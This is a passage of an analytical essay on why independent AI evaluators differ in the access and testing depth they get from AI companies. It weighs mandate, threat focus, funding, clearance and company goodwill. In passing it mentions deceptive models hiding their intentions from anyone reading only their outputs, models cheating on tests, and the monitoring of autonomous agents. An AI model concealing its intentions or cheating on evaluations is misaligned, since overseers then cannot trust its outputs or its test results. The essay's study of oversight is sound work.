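The two accounts could both be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more harshly when the information embarrasses it. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep those details private, but it is then asking readers to trust its description of a dispute in which it has an obvious interest.

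Whatever the truth about the dismissals, OpenAI employees now have a reason to be careful with METR. Evaluators often know to ask for a document because an employee has told them it exists. METR's formal access did not end, however. On 22 October it published the results of its three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, though some or all of that work may predate the dismissals.

### Five explanations against the cases

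The evaluators differ in their mandates, the threats they study, their funding and staff, their security clearance, and how much they rely on companies' goodwill. Any of these could explain the differences in access and elicitation. Each explanation implies a different pattern across the evaluators, so comparing the cases can help show which explanations hold.

Some differences between evaluators' tests match their mandates, but mandate is not the main cause, because mandates as broad as AISI's and CAISI's allow very different tests. AISI has to warn a government about attackers, and it looks for the most a model can do. CAISI has to produce measurements that others can use, and it fixed its benchmarks in advance and gave DeepSeek V4 Pro modest token budgets. But two months after publishing that evaluation, and with its mandate unchanged, CAISI put its name to the Kimi K3 assessment, which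 used 100 million tokens per network attack and had the American models' safeguards off. AISI likewise uses budgets of both 2.5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the question.

The threat each evaluator studies better explains what it asks for. Hacking takes long attempts and models that don't refuse, and AISI's cyber tests have both. To judge whether a company would notice agents acting on their own, METR needs to know how the company monitors them. Apollo wants access to activations because a deceptive model may hide its intentions from anyone who reads only its answers.

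The release date seems to account for the access evaluators receive better than any of the five explanations. AISI and Apollo study quite different threats, but each had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, while another METR project at Anthropic, which did not have to finish before a model went on sale, ran for eleven weeks in the same period.

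AISI has far more money than CAISI and has published tests with much larger token budgets, as you would expect if money limited how thoroughly evaluators elicit capabilities. But the cost of tokens can't explain the difference. At AISI's average cost per run, testing a model five times on each of 71 hacking exercises would cost about 0.04% of CAISI's funding for the year. Staff are a more plausible constraint, because people have to build scaffolds, read transcripts and look for cheating. AISI can struggle to recruit too. It pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down far larger packages from AI companies.

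Differences in access also have little to do with money. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks of work, which even a small organisation could afford. The project was unusual because Anthropic allowed it. METR's list of what it saw, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power spent in each area, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

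Security clearance may help government institutes see some sensitive material, but it does not ensure that companies tell them how they train their models. AISI had early access to Mythos, and in its work on chemical and biological weapons, officials can share knowledge of real threats that they would not give a nonprofit. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers do not receive information about training, while METR saw a good deal of it at Anthropic.

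METR describes background and reference checks on its staff, which are much less thorough than government vetting. It had two security incidents earlier in 2026, including a failed attempt to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR called both near misses and increased its spending on security (METR, 2026). About six weeks after METR disclosed the incidents, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR's team. Anthropic evidently cared about security, since it supplied its own hardware, but it did not require government clearance.

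The remaining explanation is that access depends on companies' goodwill. If so, we would expect evaluators to accept restrictive terms, soften their criticism, and lose access when they don't. METR's terms and its admissions about the Frontier Risk Report fit the first two predictions. Goodwill can also explain why the same evaluator's terms have varied so much between companies, and over time with the same company, since each company decides for itself.

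The last prediction does not fit METR's history with Anthropic. In its critical May 2026 review of the company's February risk report, METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

In November METR criticised Anthropic again, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review too, but the criticism still appeared.

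Anthropic's tolerance is limited evidence about how other companies would behave. It had publicly committed to stronger outside assessment in September, so dropping METR would have been embarrassing, and a company that has made no such promise might react differently. METR also agreed with Anthropic in both reviews that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen how a company responds when METR finds from the company's confidential data that a model is too dangerous to use.

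Tests of open-weight models show that developers' lack of goodwill is also a poor explanation for weak elicitation. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on hardware it chose, so DeepSeek could not have cut the test short. CAISI still limited each attempt to at most a million weighted tokens, and its report doesn't mention fine-tuning. In its July study of open-weight models, AISI did not tailor the elicitation to each model, because it prioritised comparing them consistently. These limits came from the evaluators' own aims, and perhaps from a shortage of staff time, so a law that guaranteed access to closed models would not remove them.
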